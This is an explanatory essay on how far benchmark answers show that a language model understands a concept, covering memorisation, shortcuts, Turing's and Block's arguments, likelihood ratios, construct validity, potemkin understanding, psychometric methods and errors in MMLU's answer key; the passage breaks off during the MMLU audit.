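# Judging from its answers whether a language model understands

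## What understanding is and what a correct answer can show

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and it answers a question by producing one word or piece of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. To find out what a model understands, researchers and companies usually give it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and compare its score with those of other models or people. One popular benchmark, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, including anatomy and world history, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly (Ananya, *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, Science News, 2024). The claim that a model understands anatomy is an inference from its score, and philosophers and computer scientists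 have argued over such inferences since 1950.

Some evaluators reject the inference altogether. In the same article, the computer scientist Yanai Elazar says that a good score on a dataset shows only that the model does well on that dataset. Applied strictly, that view would also rule out drawing broader conclusions from school examinations. Teachers draw such conclusions from a few dozen answers every term, and are mostly right to, because they know a good deal about how pupils arrive at their answers. A tester cannot assume the same knowledge about a language model.

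### How a model comes to give a right answer

Training begins with an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), the text is "The best pet is a", and "dog" is a likely next token, with "cat" somewhat less likely. The text itself supplies the correct token, so nobody has to label it by hand. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more probable. Developers later train the model on sample problems with worked solutions, on human ratings of its answers and, in subjects like mathematics and programming, on problems whose solutions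 another program can check. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) attributes to these later stages the "reasoning models" that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Every stage scores the text the model produces rather than the internal workings that produce it.

A right answer can therefore have different origins. The training text may have included the question with its answer, which evaluators call contamination, and the model may have memorized the pair. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to a student copying from an answer key found on the internet. Language models are neural networks, which can memorize a great deal. In experiments that Millière and Buckner cite, networks could reproduce the assigned labels for millions of items, even though researchers had assigned the labels at random and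 there was no pattern to learn.

A question may also contain a clue, which evaluators call a shortcut, that lets a model answer correctly without understanding. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks what "it" refers to in the sentence "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster." A model that has seen "sports car" near "fast" often enough will correctly pick the sports car, even if it has no notion of one vehicle overtaking another.

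The model may also have grasped the concept. The clearest evidence that this happens is an effect called grokking, which Beckmann and Queloz describe. A network spends a long stretch of training apparently memorising its examples, then suddenly begins to handle examples it has never met. Measures of its internal complexity typically fall at the same time, as if a compact rule had replaced a long list. A tester who asked only about the training examples would miss the change, because the network gets those right both before and after it. Beckmann and Queloz add that a single model uses a mixture of crude and sophisticated mechanisms, so it may recite one answer and work out the next.

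### Facts and concepts, performance and competence

A stored answer is enough for knowing a single fact, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A concept is a rule or category that applies to many cases. The usual English definition of a haiku, three lines of five, seven and five syllables, can be used to classify any poem, including one not yet written. In game theory, a dominant strategy is a course of action that serves a player at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other players do, and the concept applies even to games that nobody has yet invented. Understanding a concept, in the sense that matters for judging answers, means grasping it well enough to apply it correctly across the cases it covers, including unfamiliar ones.

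This working sense is consistent with the philosophical literature. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) starts from the commonsense idea that to understand something is to see how its parts connect. To make the metaphor of seeing more definite, it cites the philosopher James Woodward's idea that someone who understands a system can say what would have happened if things had been different. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. A reader may count syllables reliably but not know how to count a line containing "fire", which some speakers pronounce as one syllable and others as two. Learning a definition by heart, however, only adds one more fact to what someone knows.

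Testers also distinguish performance, what a test-taker does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability they want to learn about. How well a test measures that ability is its construct validity. The student with the answer key performs well without the competence, but people also often perform badly despite having it. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite an earlier finding that people who can state the rule for telling odd numbers from even ones often take 798 for odd, and that many who get it right still call 798 "less even" than 400. In their own experiment, 142 people and 46 language models completed short everyday scenarios by choosing between two endings, for example whether a glass breaks when someone bumps it off a table. The people chose correctly 71% of the time. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their errors when they met the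 same item again, which suggests that the errors were not just due to inattention. Studdiford and Lupyan favour the explanation that everyday reasoning, in both people and models, is largely pattern matching. But they concede that uneven answers by themselves are also compatible with an abstract competence that shows in some cases and not in others, so a wrong answer doesn't settle whether a test-taker understands any more than a right one does.

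### Turing's oral examination

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge converses in writing with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing considered an objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that examiners already use a version of the game without the human player in oral exams, to discover whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

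Turing then invents an example in which an examiner questions a candidate who has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan. The candidate agrees that it would, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then gets the candidate to agree that Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, calls Christmas to mind in a way, and points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The candidate answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

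Each question in the examination follows up on the last answer, so the candidate cannot have prepared for it, and the questions cover quite separate subjects, from metre to what people find flattering. Someone who had only memorised the poem would be stuck almost at once. Turing does not think Jefferson would call a machine "an easy contrivance" if its answers were as satisfactory and sustained as these. He takes the phrase to cover tricks such as playing a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

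Much depends on the examiner, though. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block recalls a program of about two hundred lines by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. It imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and returning stock phrases. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But people who set out to probe the program were rarely fooled for long.

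### Block's lookup machine

Block takes his opponents' view to be that intelligence, meaning the possession of thought or reason, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He objects by describing a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence. His objection does not rely on gullible judges, because he grants his opponents a sound definition of a "sensible" reply.

English has finitely many words and a typist can type only so many in an hour, so there are finitely many possible hour-long typed conversations. A large and clever team picks out the ones in which one party makes sense throughout, and the machine stores them. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth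 sentence. The machine can continue like this for the full hour and pass, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies came from the team.

Block's argument makes a strong case that sensible replies, even to every possible question, do not logically guarantee thought, so it matters how a system produces them. It does not follow that good answers are no evidence of understanding, or that a machine must work like a brain in order to think. Block accepts that Martians whose psychology differs from ours could be intelligent, and he rules out only certain ways of producing behaviour. He compares his machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Some philosophers reject Block's conclusion. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour,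 rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

An obvious objection to Block is that no such table could exist. He estimates that there are 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, of which perhaps 10^15 make sense. If an hour-long conversation has a hundred sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that this doesn't matter, because his opponents are making a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

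Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test a machine of this type could pass under the laws of physics. Speech at 200 words a minute, with about 5 bits of information per word, carries β ≈ 16.7 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations lasting t seconds grows as 2^(βt). A store of radius r holds αr³ bits, where α stands for the density of storage. If each conversation takes up at least one bit, the longest test the machine can pass is

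t = log₂(αr³) / β.

Because of the logarithm, making the store much larger adds almost no time. With one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres on a side) and a store the size of the universe, the machine lasts 36.6 seconds. In a universe ten times older, it would last 37.2 seconds. Signals must also have time to cross the store during the conversation, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius with a terabit in each cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

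These figures rule out a pure lookup table as the explanation for a long, free conversation, but not for a score on a fixed benchmark. The correct letters for 16,000 four-option questions take up 32,000 bits, or four kilobytes, and a model with billions of parameters has room for that many times over. Turing's examination is convincing because the examiner can ask follow-up questions that nobody could have listed in advance, which a published multiple-choice test doesn't allow.

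Millière and Buckner treat Block's machine as the null hypothesis about language models, the explanation that evidence has to overturn. They conclude that models sometimes reproduce training text but can also blend patterns from it into something new. Later results suggest the same. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that by 2025 models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year.

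### Whether the word applies to models at all

People who agree on everything a model can do may still disagree about whether it understands. Some hold that understanding is simply a matter of what a system can do. Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* (2022), calls this the duck test, after the saying that whatever looks, swims and quacks like a duck probably is one. Trott leans towards this view because it keeps the question open to experiment, but admits that it has drawbacks. Any choice of how many tests a model must pass, and with what score, looks arbitrary. Those who adopt the view must also accept what it implies when models pass the tests psychologists use to detect a grasp of other people's beliefs.

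Others, including Block, think that whether a system understands depends on how it produces its answers. Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a list of past observations, and EQUATION computes d = ½gt² from Newton's laws. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. A scientist who equates understanding with benchmark scores will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. One who cares about internal structure will say EQUATION does, since only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. The two scientists may be closer than they seem, because LOOK-UP can't give an answer for a time between two entries in its list. Anyone who thinks a system should be able to handle unfamiliar cases therefore has a reason to prefer EQUATION too.

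This second camp has difficulty saying which inner workings count. Block admits that he cannot specify the "richness" of processing that his machine lacks. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives more definite criteria, on which a system understands a property of its target if it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that current systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured" and unifies its subject only weakly.

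The most sceptical view is that a system trained only on text cannot understand language. Trott traces its clearest statement to the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that meaning connects words to something outside language, such as a speaker's intention, and that a system exposed only to words cannot learn that connection. The philosopher John Searle had earlier imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. His replies are good, but he doesn't understand them. In a Quanta Magazine column, Mitchell similarly argues that understanding language requires understanding the world. Even Kempt and Lavie deny that today's reasoning models understand in the demanding philosophical sense, although they think these models have outgrown the old description of language models as "stochastic parrots" and that their simulated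 reasoning is a form of reasoning.

Trott points out that if a model cannot understand, as this view holds, then any test of understanding it passes must be a bad test, including tests that psychologists accept for people. Keller and Eisenmann argue against a related claim, that a program trained merely to predict the next word can contain nothing more sophisticated than word statistics. They observe that evolution selects for survival and reproduction, and that these simple aims produced territories and social bonds. They also mention that many leading models now process images, audio or video besides text, so an argument about systems trained on text alone no longer applies to them without changes. Trott reads Bender and Koller as allowing that such models might partly understand.

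Separating two meanings of "understanding" makes the dispute somewhat less heated. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that people have, and says that models lack the second kind. The working sense above is close to functional understanding. A model could understand in this sense whether or not it has subjective experience, and its answers to questions can be evidence for or against such understanding.

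### How much a right answer is worth

How strongly an answer counts depends on a comparison. A right answer favours understanding only so far as a model that understands would be more likely to give it than a model that does not. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

likelihood ratio = P(right answer, if the model understands) ÷ P(right answer, if it does not).

Multiplying the odds one gave to understanding beforehand by this ratio yields the odds one should give it afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model which understands a concept answers a four-option question about it correctly 95% of the time, and that a model which does not understand picks at random and is right 25% of the time. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.25 = 3.8. Someone who began with even odds, 1 to 1, now has odds of 3.8 to 1, which is a probability of 3.8 ÷ 4.8, or 79%. The picture changes with the way in which the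 model without understanding gets its answers:

| If the model does not understand, it … | Chance of a right answer | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| guesses among four options | 25% | 3.8 | 79% |
| follows a cue that works 70% of the time | 70% | 1.4 | 58% |
| has memorised the item | 95% | 1 | 50% |

In the last row, the right answer is no evidence of understanding. A tester seldom knows which row applies, and even a moderate suspicion of memorisation weakens the evidence considerably. If a model without understanding is as likely to have memorised the item as to be guessing, its chance of a right answer is the average of 95% and 25%, which is 60%, and the ratio drops to about 1.6. A right answer then raises the probability that the model understands from 50% to only 61%.

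The ratio can also fall below 1. Suppose a tester has one right answer from the falling-object test and doesn't know which of the two systems produced it. The ratio for EQUATION over the lookup table is 0.76 ÷ 0.83 = 0.92, so the answer is very slight evidence for the lookup table.

Researchers can sometimes measure the denominator instead of assuming it. Ananya reports an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues took sentences like the sports-car one, where "it" could refer to either of two things, and altered them until they made no sense. The language model RoBERTa still chose the "right" candidate at least 60% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so something other than the sense of the sentence was helping the model choose, and 50% was too low a figure for the denominator.

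By the same arithmetic, a wrong answer under the guessing model above has a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or one fifteenth, which lowers a 50% probability of understanding to about 6%. This assumes that a test-taker who understands answers wrongly only 5% of the time. But the people in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment chose the wrong one of two options 29% of the time. If we assume they understand what happens to glasses and tables, a wrong answer on such items has a ratio of 0.29 ÷ 0.50 = 0.58 and lowers a 50% probability only to 37%.

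The result also depends on the prior probability. If the prior is 10%, the ratio of 3.8 raises it to about 30%. A reader who is certain that a text-trained system cannot understand has a prior of zero, which no ratio can change. A longer test does not necessarily provide more evidence. If the questions are independent, their ratios multiply, so ten right answers with a ratio of 3.8 each give a combined ratio of more than 600,000. Right answers to memorised questions have a ratio of 1, so even ten thousand of them leave the probability unchanged.

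## Stating what the answers are supposed to prove

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, so a tester has to state both before putting numbers to either. If one hypothesis is that the model understands algebra, the tester can't observe that understanding directly and has to infer it from a set of answers. The first step is to write down the claim those answers are meant to support, along with every inference needed to get from the answers to the claim.

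### One score, three claims

Suppose a model scores 15 out of 20 on an algebra test. The narrowest claim is that it answers 75% of these questions correctly. Even this claim can be wrong if the answer key has errors or the scoring program misreads the answers. For example, a model that solves an equation but replies in a full sentence gets no credit if the program expects a bare number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that 21.1% of the benchmarks it reviewed require a special output format, which can by itself lower a model's score.

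The next claim is "the model would answer about 75% of similar questions". To support it, the 20 questions must be a random sample from a larger set and must not have appeared in the model's training data. The tester also has to allow for luck. With 20 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. With 1,500 right answers out of 2,000, it narrows to between 73% and 77%. The tester must also define "similar". The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that a score on AIME questions would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers.

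The claim that a model understands algebra goes beyond what a test measures directly. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, which a tester can only infer. Accuracy on the algebra questions in a particular textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. They argue that a claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. High accuracy on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. They add that a score that doesn't establish the larger claim may still establish the smaller one.

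Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't close this gap. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, imagines a coding benchmark whose scores are precise and barely change from one run to the next. But the benchmark's makers copied the questions from a website of programming lessons, and models trained on that website score highest, so the scores measure memory for particular solutions.

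The same chapter adopts Denny Borsboom's strict definition of validity: a test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in test scores. A table of scores doesn't show causes, so testers have to look for indirect evidence. For the algebra test, they would check whether the questions cover the whole subject or only linear equations, whether the score predicts how well the model handles algebra in a physics problem, and whether the score agrees more closely with scores on other algebra tests than with scores on history tests.

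### What benchmark makers write down

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark makers take this first step. They began with 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 specialists read the rest and kept 445, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, so about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Of all 445, 53.4% came with evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or error estimates to compare models.

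Of the benchmarks, 42.6% reused material from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources, with some doing both. Reuse saves a great deal of work, but someone else chose those questions for another purpose, and they are more likely to be in models' training data.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

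Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, as a worked example. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. Its makers also called it useful for probing "informal reasoning", but Bean and colleagues think the link between mathematics problems and logical reasoning needs more explanation.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

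*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why examiners can judge a person's understanding from a few answers and derives a condition under which the same method would work for models.

In the paper, X is the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept. For "haiku", X includes poems and possible definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string in X a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct, and someone who understands the concept holds f*.

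To check a person's interpretation completely, an examiner would have to compare f(x) with f*(x) for every x in X, which is impossible in practice. If the examiner leaves out even one string, z, an interpretation that is wrong only about z will pass. So if test-takers could hold any possible interpretation, no incomplete test would prove understanding.

Examinations work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku they write. Let H be the set of interpretations that people can hold, including f*. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings from X such that

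if f is in H and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

"Minimal" means that if the examiner drops any string from S, some mistaken person can pass. If H contains k mistaken interpretations, the examiner can pick one string to expose each one, so k strings are always enough.

Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways. Some know the rule of five, seven and five syllables, some accept any poem of three lines, and some follow the syllable rule but think the lines must also rhyme. The examiner shows them poems and asks whether each one is a haiku.

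| Interpretation | Poem A: 5-7-5, unrhymed, about snow | Poem B: 6-6-6, about rain | Poem C: 4-4-4, about a frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*): 5-7-5 | yes | no | no |
| Human: any three lines | yes | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) |
| Human: 5-7-5 and rhymed | no (wrong) | no | no |
| Non-human: 5-7-5, or any three lines about a frog | yes | no | yes (wrong) |

Poems A and B form a keystone set. People who insist on rhyme wrongly reject A, which is a haiku, and people who only count lines wrongly accept B, which isn't. No single poem could reveal both groups' mistakes, because the first group is wrong only about real haiku and the second only about other poems.

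The last row shows an imaginary model that applies the syllable rule correctly, except that it accepts any three-line poem about a frog, perhaps because Bashō's famous haiku is about one. A person who got A and B right would understand haiku, but the model gets both right and is still wrong about C. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of legend, and they call each string the model gets wrong, such as poem C, a potemkin.

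### When the same questions work for models

Let M be the set of interpretations that models can have. Mancoridis and colleagues show that a keystone set for people is also a valid test for models if M = H. A model's interpretation f belongs to M and therefore to H. If f agrees with f* on every string in S, then f = f* by the definition of a keystone set.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, although according to the paper's abstract, human benchmarks are valid "only" if models misunderstand concepts as people do. The proof needs every interpretation in M to be in H, but not the reverse, so the test would still work if models were free of some human mistakes. It could also work if models made mistakes that people don't. A model with the bizarre idea that only frog poems are haiku would reject poem A and fail the test. Strictly, the test requires only that no mistaken interpretation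 in M agrees with f* on the whole of S, which means that there are no potemkins.

The weaker condition is hard to check, however. Teachers know H fairly well from years of marking, but nobody has a comparable list for M. Adding poem C to the test would expose the frog rule but miss a similar rule about crows. If models made mistakes similar to people's, that would be a good reason to trust the test. Otherwise, a tester needs other evidence about how models go wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues found models that defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them, so the condition can fail in practice.

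The framework also treats an interpretation as a fixed list of yes and no answers, but people and models that have grasped a rule still make slips. A likelihood ratio can allow for this by comparing how often those who understand a concept pass with how often those who misunderstand it do. With a perfect keystone set, no person who misunderstands the concept passes, but some models might. If one in five models that misunderstood the concept passed, and every model that understood it did, the ratio would be 5. A pass would then raise a 50% probability of understanding to 83%, which is useful evidence but well short of proof.

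### Exam questions calibrated on people

Test companies don't choose questions by listing every possible misunderstanding. As Roschelle explains in *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*, they try out a large bank of questions on a sample of students and keep those that separate stronger students from weaker ones. Their usual tool is item response theory, which fits a curve to each question, or item. In one common version, the probability that a person of ability θ answers correctly is

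p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates people near that level, and c is the chance of guessing right. Take a four-option item with c = 0.25 and a = 1. A student whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has a 91% chance.

The company estimates a and b from people's answers, so they describe how the item works on people. Roschelle objects that nobody collected the data needed to say how it works on a model. An item may separate good students from weak ones because the weak ones haven't read the textbook. It may not separate good models from weak ones if they have all trained on the textbook and on thousands of discussions of it.

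Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare giving a human test to a model with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. Before using a test to compare people with models, they argue, researchers should check it for measurement invariance. If X stands for the answers, ξ for the ability and g for the group a test-taker belongs to, a test is invariant when

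F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the distribution of the answers. This means that among test-takers of the same ability y, the pattern of answers doesn't depend on whether they are people or models. If it does depend on that, equal scores need not mean equal ability.

Personality questionnaires provide an example of how a score can mislead. People rate statements from 1 to 5, and the scorer reverses the scale for some of them. If the scorer reverses half, a model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on one half and 2 on the other, for an average of 3. In one human reference sample, the averages for different traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model appears to have a typical human personality even though it gave the same answer to every statement.

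Human exams can still be useful for testing models without that guarantee. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites studies in which models answered exam questions and reproduced much of the human order of difficulty, though the extent varied widely between subjects and tests. The actual levels of difficulty matched less well. On 1,031 items from a national achievement test in Brazil, ten models systematically underestimated how hard the items were. A tester who wants to use a human exam can run this kind of comparison first, rather than assume that the exam works for models as it does for people.

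### Looking for the abilities behind the scores

If benchmarks measure different abilities, the scores of many models ought to show it. Two algebra tests should rank models in much the same order, which psychologists call convergent validity. An algebra test and a history test should agree less, which they call discriminant validity. One way to look for such patterns is factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, called factors, plus an error peculiar to that test:

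B = LF + E.

Here B holds the scores, F each model's level on each factor, L the weights and E the errors. Software finds the weights and factors that best fit the scores, and the researcher has to decide what the factors mean.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied this method to 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. A single factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. The number of parameters explained nearly half of the variation in this factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor is a stand-in for size rather than a general ability.

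Kearns then built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities influence its scores along an S-shaped curve. This produced three main factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first is associated with simple counting and parsing, the second with tasks on topics such as sarcasm and everyday causes, and the third with following a situation through several steps.

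These three factors look more like abilities, but the evidence is weak. When Kearns kept the curve but left out size, almost the same three factors appeared, so the curve alone seems to have broken up the dominant factor. All three factors still rise with size. The new model predicted scores on unseen tasks more accurately than a rival method for 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

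Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings on "reasoning" benchmarks often agreed with rankings on "knowledge" benchmarks as closely as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. To check this on individual questions, the researchers hid a fifth of the results and predicted them in two ways, using either a single ability per model for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate ability for each benchmark. Using separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

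Benchmarks tended to rank models similarly when they shared an answer format, which was about twice as strong a predictor as sharing a concept. The formats were multiple choice, short answers graded by exact match, and free-form answers graded by another language model.

*BenchMIRT*, a method that the Allen Institute for AI published in September 2026, extends item response theory so that one question can draw on several abilities. The researchers fitted it to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which they identify as general reasoning and safety, and the same two appeared each time they repeated it.

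Both studies found that BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes, is more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to the benchmarks it is supposed to be grouped with. Desai and colleagues quote a question in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might an unprejudiced model that reasons badly.

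A correlation between reasoning and knowledge scores doesn't show that the two are the same thing in a model. In a primary school, children with bigger feet tend to know more words because they are older. Similarly, some models are better than others at nearly everything, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this. Scores alone may not be enough to tell whether reasoning and knowledge are distinct. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a case in which two related abilities produce exactly the same correlations as one general ability with two specialised ones.

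Factor studies also detect only differences between models. If every model in the sample accepted all three-line frog poems as haiku, that mistake would not appear in any factor. So these methods can show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what its scores measure, as with BBQ, but they can't show that a particular model understands algebra.

### Ranking models without proving understanding

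A benchmark can be useful even if nobody knows which ability it measures. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Machine learning researchers put test questions on the internet and competed on them for years, although statisticians recommended keeping them locked away. This should have made the results meaningless, but the field still advanced.

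Hardt's explanation is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores don't. Models that did better on ImageNet, the leading image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, also did better on many other datasets. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy changed even between similar datasets. For the algebra test, this would make "model P does better than model Q" a safer conclusion than "model P would answer 75% of similar questions".

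Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes two uses of a benchmark. A developer who wants to know whether a change improved a model needs a compass, which only has to point in the right direction. Someone who wants to claim that the model understands algebra needs a certificate. On this view, defenders of benchmarks are usually defending their use as a compass, while critics are attacking their use as a certificate.

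Benchmark rankings have also become less reliable with language models. Developers train on different collections of web text, and outsiders seldom know what is in them, so a weaker model may score higher because it was trained on more questions like those in the test. Hardt suggests training every model on the same practice material before testing. Many benchmarks also combine many different tasks into one ranking, and on some popular ones, adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview about Hardt's new book on benchmarking, reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

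Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models trained on the same data, but not that a high rank measures a trait such as intelligence. They point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over all questions, a ten-percentage-point gain in law raises a model's score almost six times as much as the same gain in chemistry. One model can therefore score higher than another on MMLU while being substantially worse at chemistry.

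## Checking the answer key and the sources behind it

Testers score a model on a benchmark like MMLU by comparing its answers with the answer key, the list of answers the benchmark counts as correct. People compile these keys, often from textbooks and websites, and they make mistakes. Models also learn from textbooks and websites, so a model can pick up a false belief from the same kind of source that misled whoever wrote the key.

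One popular but mistaken explanation of how aircraft fly can cause both problems. According to this explanation, air that divides at the front edge of a wing has to meet again at the back edge. The upper surface is more curved and therefore longer, so the air going over it has to move faster. Faster air has lower pressure, and the difference in pressure holds the plane up. The link between speed and pressure is sound, but nothing makes the two streams meet at the back edge, and the upper one gets there first.

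The explanation also predicts far too little lift. Take a light aircraft with 16 square metres of wing, an upper surface 2% longer than the lower, and air passing below the wing at 60 metres a second. For the streams to meet, the air above must move at 61.2 metres a second. With air of ordinary density, 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre, the pressure difference is

½ × 1.225 × (61.2² − 60²) ≈ 89 pascals.

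The lift predicted by the popular explanation would hold up about 145 kilograms over the whole wing, but a four-seat plane of this size weighs around a tonne. A real wing pushes air downwards, and the air above it moves much faster than the popular explanation predicts.

Suppose a test asks which stream reaches the back edge first. There are four possible cases:

| | Model's answer matches the key | Model's answer differs from the key |
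|---|---|---|
| **Key is right** ("the upper one") | The model may understand, or it may have guessed, followed a shortcut or memorised the answer | The model is wrong, or the grader failed to recognise a right answer |
| **Key is wrong** ("they arrive together") | The model has learned the same mistake, memorised the key or guessed | The model may be right, or wrong in another way ("the lower one") |

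The model gets a point in both cases on the left and in neither case on the right, so someone has to check the key to find out which row a question belongs to.

### What audits have found

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts rechecked 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and then whether the key listed that option. Where possible, they looked up the question's source. They found flaws in more than 9% of the 5,700 questions. Because some subjects have many more questions than others, Gema and colleagues adjusted for size and estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is flawed.

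Virology was the worst subject, with flaws in 57% of the questions and a wrong key in about 30%. Many of these questions were easy, and MMLU's makers may have introduced the errors when they extracted the questions from a textbook. In one formal logic question, the key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two formulas are equivalent. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

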